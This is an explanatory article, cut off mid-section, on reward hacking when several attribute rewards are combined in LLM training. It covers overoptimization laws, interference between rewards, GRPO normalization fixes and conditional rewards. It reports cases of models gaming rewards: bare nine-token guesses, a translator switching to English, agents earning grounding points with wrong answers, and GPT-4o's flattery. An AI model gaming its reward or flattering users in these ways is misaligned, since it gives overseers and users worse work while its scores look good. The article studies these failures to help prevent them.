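# Reward hacking and spurious correlations when several attribute rewards are combined

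## What is a combined attribute reward, and how can it be hacked?

A combined attribute reward merges several learned scores into one training signal for a language model. Each score rates one aspect of a response, such as its helpfulness, factual accuracy or wordiness. Developers usually multiply each score by a weight, add up the results and train the model to write answers with a high total. Reward hacking occurs when the model raises that total by exploiting flaws in the scores, or in the rule that merges them, without getting better at what the developers wanted to measure.

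The technique extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting language models to human preferences. Basic RLHF uses a single score.

### From preferences to a score

RLHF begins with a language model already fine-tuned on example answers. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices as preference data and use them to train a reward model. The reward model is usually another language model with a new output layer, the reward head, which turns a prompt x and a response y into one number, r(x, y).

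The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, links these numbers to the annotators' choices. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A))).

The matching loss, in the form that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, give it, is the average over all pairs of

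−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If both responses have the same score, the predicted probability that the chosen one is preferred is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, and the pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly have the strongest effect.

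Preference data records which answer the annotator chose, but not why. If people usually picked the longer answer, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring longer answers higher. A spurious correlation is a link like this between a feature and preference that holds in the data but does not reflect quality.

### Training and selecting against the score

The language model in training is the policy, written π. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), has it write responses, scores them with the reward model and makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, so that the policy in fact maximizes

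r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

The logarithm is large when a response is likely under the policy but unlikely under the starting model. Its average over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on the starting model's responses, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations.

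Best-of-n sampling applies the same pressure without changing the policy's parameters. The model writes n responses, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Researchers usually calculate the KL divergence of this procedure as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for 16 samples and only about 10 for 60,000. They like the method because they can vary the pressure precisely by changing n.

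### Splitting one preference into attributes

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a published NVIDIA dataset of 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. At least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers trained a reward model to predict all five ratings by regression, which minimizes the squared difference between the predictions and the ratings.

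Wang and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this to Bradley–Terry training. First, the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be no better than a response that scores 2 on another. Ratings on a fixed scale avoid this problem. Second, a reward model that has to predict verbosity as a separate score is more likely to distinguish it from quality, and so less likely to learn a spurious correlation between them. In their data, though, verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, compared with 0.94 for correctness, 0.50 for coherence and 0.18 for complexity.

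Some attributes have more reliable ratings than others, though. Agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, reached 0.79 for correctness and helpfulness after heavy filtering, 0.55 for verbosity, and only 0.43 for coherence and complexity. A head trained on noisy ratings will add some of that noise to any total that includes its score.

Developers build such rewards in three main ways:

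- **Separate models.** Each attribute, or each kind of data, gets its own reward model, and the developers merge the outputs. This is flexible but needs one pass through a large network per model. Zhang and colleagues also found that a weak attribute model can drag down the merged score: in one best-of-n test, averaging it with a good preference model gave worse results than an ordinary preference model alone.
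- **Several heads on one network.** The HelpSteer2 reward model works this way, with a single linear layer that turns the network's final representation of a response into five numbers. *Pragma-VL* (2026), on models that handle both images and text, adds a step: a helpfulness head and a harmlessness head feed a small third head, which learns how to weigh them. In that work a version with only one head taught the policy to give stock refusals to harmful and legitimate requests alike.
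- **A reward with a cost limit.** Training maximizes one score while a cost model, a learned score of harmfulness, must stay below a set level.

Wherever the scores come from, a weighted sum is the simplest way to merge them. For selecting training pairs and for PPO, Wang and colleagues used

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence,

with weights that they chose because they best separated good from bad responses on a benchmark for reward models. Complexity and verbosity got no weight at all.

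Such a sum lets a gain in one attribute offset a loss in another. At these weights, a response that loses one point of correctness keeps the same total reward if it gains 1.23 points of helpfulness or 1.78 points of coherence. This hardly matters among the annotated responses, because the helpful ones are nearly always correct. But a policy in training writes new responses, and the same correlation may not hold in them. PPO on this sum raised the model's grade on a general chat benchmark from 7.96 to 8.13, but its score on TruthfulQA, the team's test for correctness, fell from 0.60 to 0.56, even though correctness had the largest weight. The team suspects that the training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses. The sum is probably not the whole cause, since a different training method that used the same sum to pick its examples scored 0.63.

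Researchers disagree about whether combining attributes makes hacking harder. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does, because a policy has to do well on all of them at once. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training tool-using agents, describes the opposite experience with a reward that summed five terms, one for correctness and four for good working habits, such as grounding an answer in retrieved text. The agent earned the grounding points even when its answer was wrong, and appearing to work well was often easier than being correct. Zhang and colleagues' argument requires a rule that heavily penalizes a low score on any one attribute, whereas a plain sum allows high scores on the others to make up for it.

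### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

To tell whether a policy has hacked its reward, researchers need a second score to compare with the one it was trained on. The proxy reward is the imperfect score that training optimizes. The gold reward is a more trusted score that researchers use only to check the result. Human judgment would be the natural choice for the gold reward, but it costs too much to collect at every step of many training runs.

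Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a simulation that later work has often copied. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimized policies from the GPT-3 family against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

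The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward rose with it at first, flattened and then fell. This last stage, in which the proxy still improves while the gold reward declines, is overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how fast the gold reward improves early on, and β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty above, that describes how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best place to stop, which is d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The team fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

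Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the decline came later and was gentler. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Larger policies gained less from the training than smaller ones, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked like stopping early. The team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

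Noise causes part of the shortfall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score, and the share of each gain that is real equals the gold reward's variance divided by the proxy's variance. This share is always positive, so such noise can slow the gold reward's rise but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to extrapolation. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy keeps giving higher scores to longer answers, even at lengths where the extra words no longer help.

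Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy improves on the proxy even on new prompts, but the proxy is the wrong objective.

These experiments are four years old, and their models are small by current standards, but the pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the simulation with a gold model of 70 billion parameters in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They also proved that, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain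 grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore only about doubles the KL divergence that the data can support. In best-of-n tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward when the labels had no noise.

A natural remedy is to collect fresh preferences on the new policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again. Gao and colleagues predicted, without testing it, that splitting the same total distance into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using four rounds, a policy of 410 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. After a single round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once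 the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best, as did restarting the policy from the original model each time, because a policy that had already overoptimized seldom recovered. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every set-up. The diminishing gains resemble the logarithm in Gao and colleagues' prediction, but the prediction assumes that distances add up across rounds, which they do not when the policy restarts each time.

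### Three failures that look alike

All of these simulations use one proxy score. When several scores are combined, the total can rise while quality falls for different reasons, which need different fixes. The invented scores below, on the 0–4 scale, show three cases for a combined reward that adds a helpfulness score and a correctness score. "True correctness" is the correctness score a gold reward would give.

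| | Helpfulness score | Correctness score | True correctness | Length in words | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 150 | 5.0 |
| Interference | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 150 | 5.9 |
| Hacking of the correctness head | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 150 | 5.8 |
| Leakage of length into correctness | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 400 | 5.6 |

In the interference row, the correctness head accurately records the loss of 0.6 points, but the gain in helpfulness outweighs it. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, observed this on mathematics problems, where a small model's answers became shorter and clearer during training while their accuracy fell from its earlier peak. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, report a more drastic case. They gave a model one point for a correct answer and one for staying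 under 200 tokens (word fragments). Its answers shrank to an average of nine tokens, just a guess in the required format. It solved 14% of test problems within four attempts, compared with 48% for the same model with the correctness reward alone. Both rewards measured what they should have, so Li and colleagues attribute the hacking to the combination rather than to either reward alone.

When a policy hacks the correctness head, its correctness score goes up while its actual correctness goes down. Gao and colleagues measured the single-score version of this effect. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. Changing the weights can reduce the incentive to exploit such a head, but it doesn't correct the head's errors.

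In the leakage row, the correctness score changes with the answer's length, even though the facts are just as good. Leakage is a defect of the reward model and can exist before any policy trains against it. Training then gives the policy a chance to exploit the defect, and if the padding brings in false statements, the case also becomes hacking. Length is usually the suspected cause. *RLAR* (2026) reports outputs 30% longer when another language model did the scoring than when fixed rules supplied part of the reward.

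The combined reward rises with interference, hacking of a head, and leakage, so developers can't distinguish these problems by plotting it alone. They can detect interference by plotting each score separately. This doesn't reveal hacking of a head, because every score may be rising, so they need a gold reward or human checks to find it. To find leakage, they can change a single attribute of a response, for instance by padding it, and see which other scores move.

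Outside the laboratory, a single failure can involve both interference and leakage. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. It withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary signal that had limited flattery. This seems to be a weighting problem similar to interference. The company also notes that user ratings can favor agreeable answers, which would be leakage of agreeableness into a measure of satisfaction. Offline tests and user trials had looked good, but none of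 the tests OpenAI required before release measured flattery.

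## Why does a weighted sum of rewards improve some attributes and harm others?

Training on a weighted sum pushes up the total, but individual attribute scores can still fall. Whether an attribute's score rises depends on how it varies with the total across the responses the model currently writes. Lu and Jiang, whose mathematics experiment was the earlier example of interference, express this in a formula they call the local covariance law.

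### The covariance law

The covariance of two scores is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if responses that score high on one tend to score high on the other, and negative if they tend to score low on the other. A score's covariance with itself is its variance.

Take a single prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y. Lu and Jiang consider an idealized training step, which replaces p with the distribution q that maximizes

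E_q[s] − (1/η) KL(q‖p),

where s is the combined reward, E_q[s] is its average under q, and η is the size of the step. The solution multiplies each response's probability by exp(η s(y)) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For small η, exp(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs, which gives

q(y) ≈ p(y) × [1 + η (s(y) − E[s])].

Responses with an above-average total become more likely, in proportion to their lead. Multiplying both sides by the attribute reward r_m(y) and adding up over all responses gives the change in that attribute's average:

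change in E[r_m] ≈ η (E[r_m s] − E[r_m] E[s]) = η Cov(r_m, s).

With many prompts, the change is η times the average of the covariances on the individual prompts. If s is a weighted sum with weights λ, the covariance splits into

Cov(r_m, s) = λ_m Var(r_m) + Σ λ_j Cov(r_m, r_j), with the sum running over the other attributes j.

The first term is the attribute's own contribution and is never negative, but the other terms can be. If they outweigh the first, the attribute falls. The total doesn't fall, because it changes by η Var(s), which can't be negative.

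The sign can flip during training, because the covariances describe the responses the policy writes now, and training changes those responses. Lu and Jiang work through a case with two kinds of response, in which one attribute falls from the start. A third kind is enough to produce a flip. Suppose a model can answer a mathematics problem in three ways, with fixed scores for accuracy (which allows partial credit) and conciseness. A long ramble scores 0.1 and 0, a worked solution 0.8 and 0.2, and a bare guess 0.3 and 1.0. With equal weights, the totals are 0.1, 1.0 and 1.3. If the model mostly rambles at first, repeating the exact update with η = 1 gives these results:

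| Step | Rambles | Worked solutions | Guesses | Average accuracy | Average total | Covariance of accuracy with total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.22 | 0.30 | +0.084 |
| 2 | 35% | 40% | 24% | 0.43 | 0.75 | +0.096 |
| 4 | 6% | 44% | 49% | 0.51 | 1.09 | −0.007 |
| 10 | 0% | 13% | 87% | 0.36 | 1.26 | −0.017 |

Accuracy and the total reward rise together at first, since worked solutions and guesses are both more accurate than rambling. Once the rambling responses are almost gone, guesses start to replace worked solutions because they have a higher total reward. Accuracy then declines from a peak of about 0.51, while the total keeps rising.

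### Nine ways of combining the rewards

A more sophisticated rule than fixed weights might prevent this. Lu and Jiang compared nine rules by training small models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Five of the rules combine the rewards, including fixed weights, a Lagrangian method that adjusts the weights to enforce limits, and a non-linear rule that concentrates on the attribute doing worst. The other four compute a separate update direction for each reward and then merge the directions. They counted a run as interference if one attribute improved while another fell from its peak by more than the noise level and by more than 15% of its range.

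Lu and Jiang tested nine existing rules and their own remedy on three models. Interference appeared in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the attribute harmed each time. Eighteen of the 19 used two versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other used fixed weights on the newer Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. On the Qwen2.5 models, accuracy fell at least 0.10 below its peak under every existing rule except one that never learned the task, and the largest drop was 0.42. On one of these models, the Lagrangian and worst-attribute rules finished with the best accuracy, 0.44. They protected it partly by giving up conciseness, as their answers were three to four times as long as those from the new remedy.

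Reinforcement learning is often unstable even with one reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained a Qwen2.5 model on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 for the model trained on all three rewards with fixed weights. Accuracy fell from its peak by 0.059 with the single reward and by 0.141 with the three rewards, so most of the larger drop came from combining the rewards.

Other tasks gave similar results. When a model was trained to write code that was both correct and short, its programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed the tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4%. News summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their faithfulness score rose while their coverage of the article fell from 0.241 to 0.054. In the code task, two valid rewards interfered with each other. The summary result is closer to reward hacking, because a four-token summary has little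 room to contradict the article, so its high faithfulness score is weak evidence of quality.

The sign of the covariance predicted some of these declines but not others. In an instruction-following task, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts, and it fell by 0.04 while obedience to stated constraints rose by 0.19. In the mathematics task, fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance for any attribute, yet accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang note that their law covers one step and doesn't determine the final result of training. They suggest that training can also stall near solutions that favor the easy attributes, especially if the model initially gives little probability to the best answer. This would help explain why the outcome depends so much on the model.

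The proposed remedy, COVER, replaces CTWA, the controller in the first version of the paper. For each attribute, COVER measures the covariance between the reward and the quantity that drives the policy update, averages it over recent batches, and compares the average with a target. If the average falls short, COVER multiplies the attribute's weight by a factor that grows with the shortfall. It never lowers a weight. With a target of 0.40 for accuracy, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, and the drop from peak accuracy shrank from 0.149 to 0.101, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859.

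These gains are real but modest, and they may depend little on the covariance. With every target of 0.20 or more, the measured covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, up to 74% of the total in the best run. Increasing the weight on a schedule, without using the covariance, might work as well. A target of 0.15, which is within the covariance's usual range, gave no benefit. COVER also did not prevent the summaries from collapsing, and on a 7-billion-parameter model only one target helped reliably.

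### How the scale of a reward decides the outcome

The covariance law also shows that an attribute can lose simply because another reward uses a wider scale. Suppose two rewards have variances of 1 and 25, a covariance of −2 and equal weights of 1. The covariances with the sum are

first reward: 1 − 2 = −1

second reward: 25 − 2 = 23,

so the first attribute falls. The conflict between the two is mild, with a correlation of −2/(1 × 5) = −0.4. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation, 1 for the first and 5 for the second, makes both variances 1 and the covariance −0.4. Each reward then has a covariance of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 with the sum, and both attributes rise.

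With two rewards and equal weights, this scaling always prevents a first-order decline in either reward, because a correlation can't be lower than −1. One reward can still decline if the weights differ enough. With a weight of 0.25 on the first scaled reward and 1 on the second, the first has a covariance of 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15 with the total and falls again.

Nor is scaling a guarantee with three rewards. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, give the general formula for scaled rewards. With weights w and correlations ρ, the covariance of reward k with the total is

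w_k + Σ w_j ρ_jk, summed over the other rewards j.

Suppose three rewards each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, and the first has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the other two, which are uncorrelated with each other. The first reward's covariance with the total is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, while each of the others has a covariance of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The first attribute therefore falls and the other two rise, even though all three rewards have the same variance. Any weight between 1.2 and 1.67 on the first reward would let all three rise, but choosing it requires knowing the correlations, which change along with the policy. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that scaling rewards still implicitly chooses weights and doesn't remove the conflict between the rewards.

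### Why GRPO favors the reward with the highest variance

Scale matters in practice because of how a popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), processes rewards. GRPO, introduced in 2024, has the policy write a group of responses to each prompt, often 4 to 16. It then gives each response an advantage, which is its total reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. GRPO needs no separate network to estimate how good a typical response would be, since the group provides the comparison.

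With several rewards, most developers add them up first and calculate the advantage from the sum. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out what follows. For large groups, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

(σ_i² + X_i) / (σ σ_i),

where σ_i is the reward's standard deviation, X_i is the sum of its covariances with the other rewards, and σ is the standard deviation of the total. The numerator is the covariance from Lu and Jiang's law with equal weights. In the two-reward example above, the correlations come to −0.21 and 0.98. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't help, because it shrinks the influence of every reward by the same factor.

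A reward's high variance may be mostly noise, so it doesn't make the reward important. Ichihara and colleagues showed this with a toy problem in which a small network chooses among 50 actions. They gave three rewards the same underlying average for each action but added random noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. They also made the second reward partly oppose the first. The third reward was by far the most reliable, but GRPO learned the second and third slowly or not at all.

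MO-GRPO instead normalizes the rewards separately before adding them up, subtracting each reward's group average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each has the same correlation with the advantage, 1/√K, or 0.71 for two rewards. Changing a reward's units no longer affects the advantage.

*Two is better than one* (2026) supports the diagnosis with a controlled comparison. Two training runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model used the same prompts, random seeds and settings, and differed only in whether they scaled two rewards before or after adding them. Accuracy on school mathematics problems reached 73.0% and stayed near its peak when the run scaled the rewards separately, but peaked early and drifted down when the run added the raw rewards first.

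### The translator that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on English-to-Japanese translation with two rewards: BLEURT, a learned score for how well a translation matches a reference, and jReadability, which rates how easy a Japanese text is to read. Within a given type of text, the standard deviation was about 0.05 to 0.09 for BLEURT and about 0.13 to 0.23 for jReadability, so readability had more influence in plain GRPO. The researchers trained three models with about 3 billion parameters each. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, then compared each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training.

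| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Judged win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | none | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | none | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | none | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
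| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered BLEURT on all three models. The effect was most extreme in the Llama model, which first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one example, it produced a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability and still scored 0.57 on BLEURT. The MO-GRPO version was in Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

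The table shows two different problems, although Ichihara and colleagues call both reward hacking. The Llama result is hacking of a flawed reward, since an English sentence is not readable Japanese. Sarashina's result looks more like interference. GRPO made its language easier but somewhat less faithful, and the judge still preferred the outcome to the original in 66% of comparisons. The judge's verdicts also need some caution. It preferred the Qwen model trained with MO-GRPO in 88.8% of cases, although neither training score had moved by more than 0.01, so it must have been responding to something neither score measures.

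An experiment with Chinese separates the two problems better. The researchers replaced jReadability with TRank, a readability score that covers many languages, and measured how often the Llama model failed to write Chinese. It failed 14.7% of the time before training, 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. They then repaired the reward by adding a large penalty for text that a language detector didn't recognize as Chinese. The failure rate dropped to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. The judged win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5% for GRPO and from 71.7% to 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

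Little of MO-GRPO's advantage on this task remained once the researchers fixed the faulty score, so most of it had come from weakening the incentive to exploit that score. Scaling doesn't necessarily remove such an incentive. In the Japanese example, the English sentence gains 0.59 in readability and loses 0.12 in BLEURT. Dividing by typical standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.07 gives a gain of about 3 and a loss of about 1.7, so the English sentence would still score higher overall, though with a smaller ratio of gain to loss.

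Giving rewards equal influence can also leave a model almost unchanged when two rewards oppose each other. In a general instruction-following task, Ichihara and colleagues paired a reward model that favors long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised the Qwen model's score on the first from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its score on the second from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to where they started. The researchers consider this the right outcome for rewards that conflict and matter equally. They acknowledge that equal weights would be a poor choice if one reward had priority, such as safety over style, or if some rewards were less reliable than others.

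### Different rewards, same advantage

In *GDPO* (January 2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA reached almost the same algorithm from a different starting point, which is that GRPO discards information about how a response earned its total reward. With two responses per prompt and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, even though the second response then meets both requirements instead of one. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that GRPO treats any two sets of rewards with the same weighted sum identically.

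GDPO scales each reward separately within the group, as MO-GRPO does, then adds the results using chosen weights. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so they don't grow with the number of rewards. Without that step, some runs failed to converge. In the example with two responses, totals of 0 and 2 now produce advantages of ±1.41 before the final step, compared with ±0.71 for totals of 0 and 1.

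Scaling each reward separately can help a hard objective. Suppose that in a group of four responses, one is correct but too long, two are wrong but short, and one is wrong and too long. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.5. GDPO gives the correct one 0.63 and the short ones 0.37 each, because correctness is rarer in this group. But separate scaling doesn't always recover the lost information. When two rewards are equally weighted and all responses have the same total, each response's gain on one scaled reward exactly cancels its loss on the other, so the advantages are zero in GDPO as well. Liu and colleagues state otherwise, giving an example in which three responses earn equal totals in different ways and claiming that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages.

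On a tool-calling task with rewards for correct calls and correct format, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 32.8% and a correct-format rate of 80.7% when trained with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation also preserves the difference between total rewards of 1 and 2, but the model trained that way did not learn the format at all.

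### When the easy reward wins

In the more revealing experiment, Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The results below are for AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets. In the last row, only correct answers could earn the length point.

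| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, length point for correct answers only | 55.4% (85.6%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |

Writing shorter responses is easier than solving harder problems. With both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while its correctness dropped. Correctness recovered better with GDPO, whereas with GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps. The trained models matched or beat their original accuracy on several easier benchmarks, so the damage was greatest on the problems that seem to need the longest responses. Simple rules checked both rewards against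 the facts, so this is a clear case of valid rewards interfering with each other.

The covariance law alone can't explain the early drop. A correct answer earns at least one point and an incorrect one at most one. With equal weights, correct answers therefore never have a lower average total than incorrect ones, so the covariance of correctness with the total can't be negative on any prompt. The same holds for the nine-token guesses that Li and colleagues observed with a similar pair of rewards. Prompts on which every sampled answer is wrong are a likely explanation. Correctness doesn't vary on these prompts, so the training signal comes entirely from length. The idealized law assumes the policy can adjust its answers to each prompt independently, but a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so learning to answer briefly on one can shorten its answers to others. This may also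 be why Lu and Jiang saw accuracy fall even though hardly any covariances were negative.

Models trained with a smaller weight on length still kept almost all their answers within the length limit. Liu and colleagues tested length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on the DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Before training, 85.6% of AIME answers exceeded the limit. After training with GRPO, the shares were 2.1%, 2.5%, 2.3% and 4.9%, in order of decreasing weight. With GDPO, they were 0.2%, 1.5%, 0.8% and 3.9%. The smaller weights recovered some accuracy, up to 3.1 points for GRPO and 1.6 for GDPO.

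In GDPO, the scaling makes the weight less effective. Olaleye and colleagues show that GDPO in effect divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation within the group, so a reward that hardly varies counts for more. If 15 of 16 responses are short, the one long response gets −3.75 on the scaled length reward. If that response is correct, as half of the group are, it gets 0.97 for correctness, which is just enough to offset the length penalty at a weight of 0.25 (−0.94) but not at 0.5 (−1.88). The numbers differ on other prompts, but the example fits the clearer change at 0.25. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) modifies GDPO to address a related problem, adding a factor that adjusts each reward's influence according to how close the reward is to its maximum.

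### Paying for the easy reward only when the hard one is met

Liu and colleagues' own remedy changes the reward. A response gets the length point only if its answer is also correct. More generally, the easier reward counts only when the harder one reaches a threshold. A wrong answer now earns nothing for being short, so a group in which every answer is wrong no longer pushes the policy toward brevity. The covariance also becomes favorable by construction. If c is 1 for a correct answer and l is 1 for a short one, then

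Cov(c, c × l) = P(correct and short) × P(incorrect),

which is never negative, so the length reward can't oppose correctness on any prompt, whatever its weight.

With this change, GDPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above its level before training, and cut the share of overlong answers from 85.6% to 12.3%. The early drop in correctness was only slight. GRPO benefited less, and its average accuracy over five benchmarks stayed at 68.3% while GDPO's rose from 68.8% to 70.4%. The weights also began to work as intended, since lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 raised the share of overlong AIME answers from 12.3% to 32.8% with GDPO and from 29.2% to 51.2% with GRPO.

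The team used the same conditional length reward for programming and added a third reward for code that runs without errors. With GDPO, the third reward reduced the share of faulty programs on all four benchmarks, on one of them from 13.2% to 2.5%, but it also lowered the share of tests passed on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points. Some interference thus remained after both scaling and conditioning.

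Conditioning an easier reward on a harder one depends on the harder reward being reliable. In these experiments, a reference answer or a set of tests determined correctness. If a learned correctness head replaced them, a response that it wrongly scored as correct would also earn the length point, which would increase the incentive to hack that head.

Conditioning also makes the rewards rise and fall together. Olaleye and colleagues argue that this is a problem because a simple sum counts the variation shared by correlated rewards more than once. Their method, WAS-PO, removes the correlations before adding the rewards, which can turn a positive weight negative. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, the second reward's weight becomes negative once the correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In a mathematics experiment whose accuracy and format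 rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, WAS-PO lowered the format reward from 0.67 to 0.13. On tool calling with three or four rewards, its training reward was higher than GDPO's in all ten paired runs, by almost 4% on average, but its accuracy on new examples was slightly lower.

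## How can a policy meet a safety limit and still exploit its rewards?

In a weighted sum of rewards, a high enough helpfulness score can offset any amount of harm. A safety limit is meant to prevent this by capping the harmfulness score while training maximizes helpfulness. But the limit applies only to the average score from the cost model, so a policy can meet it while still producing some responses that score above the limit, or harm that the cost model doesn't measure.

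### Separate labels for help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) brought this approach to language models. Although the method is three years old and uses small models, later work on safety limits still builds on it.

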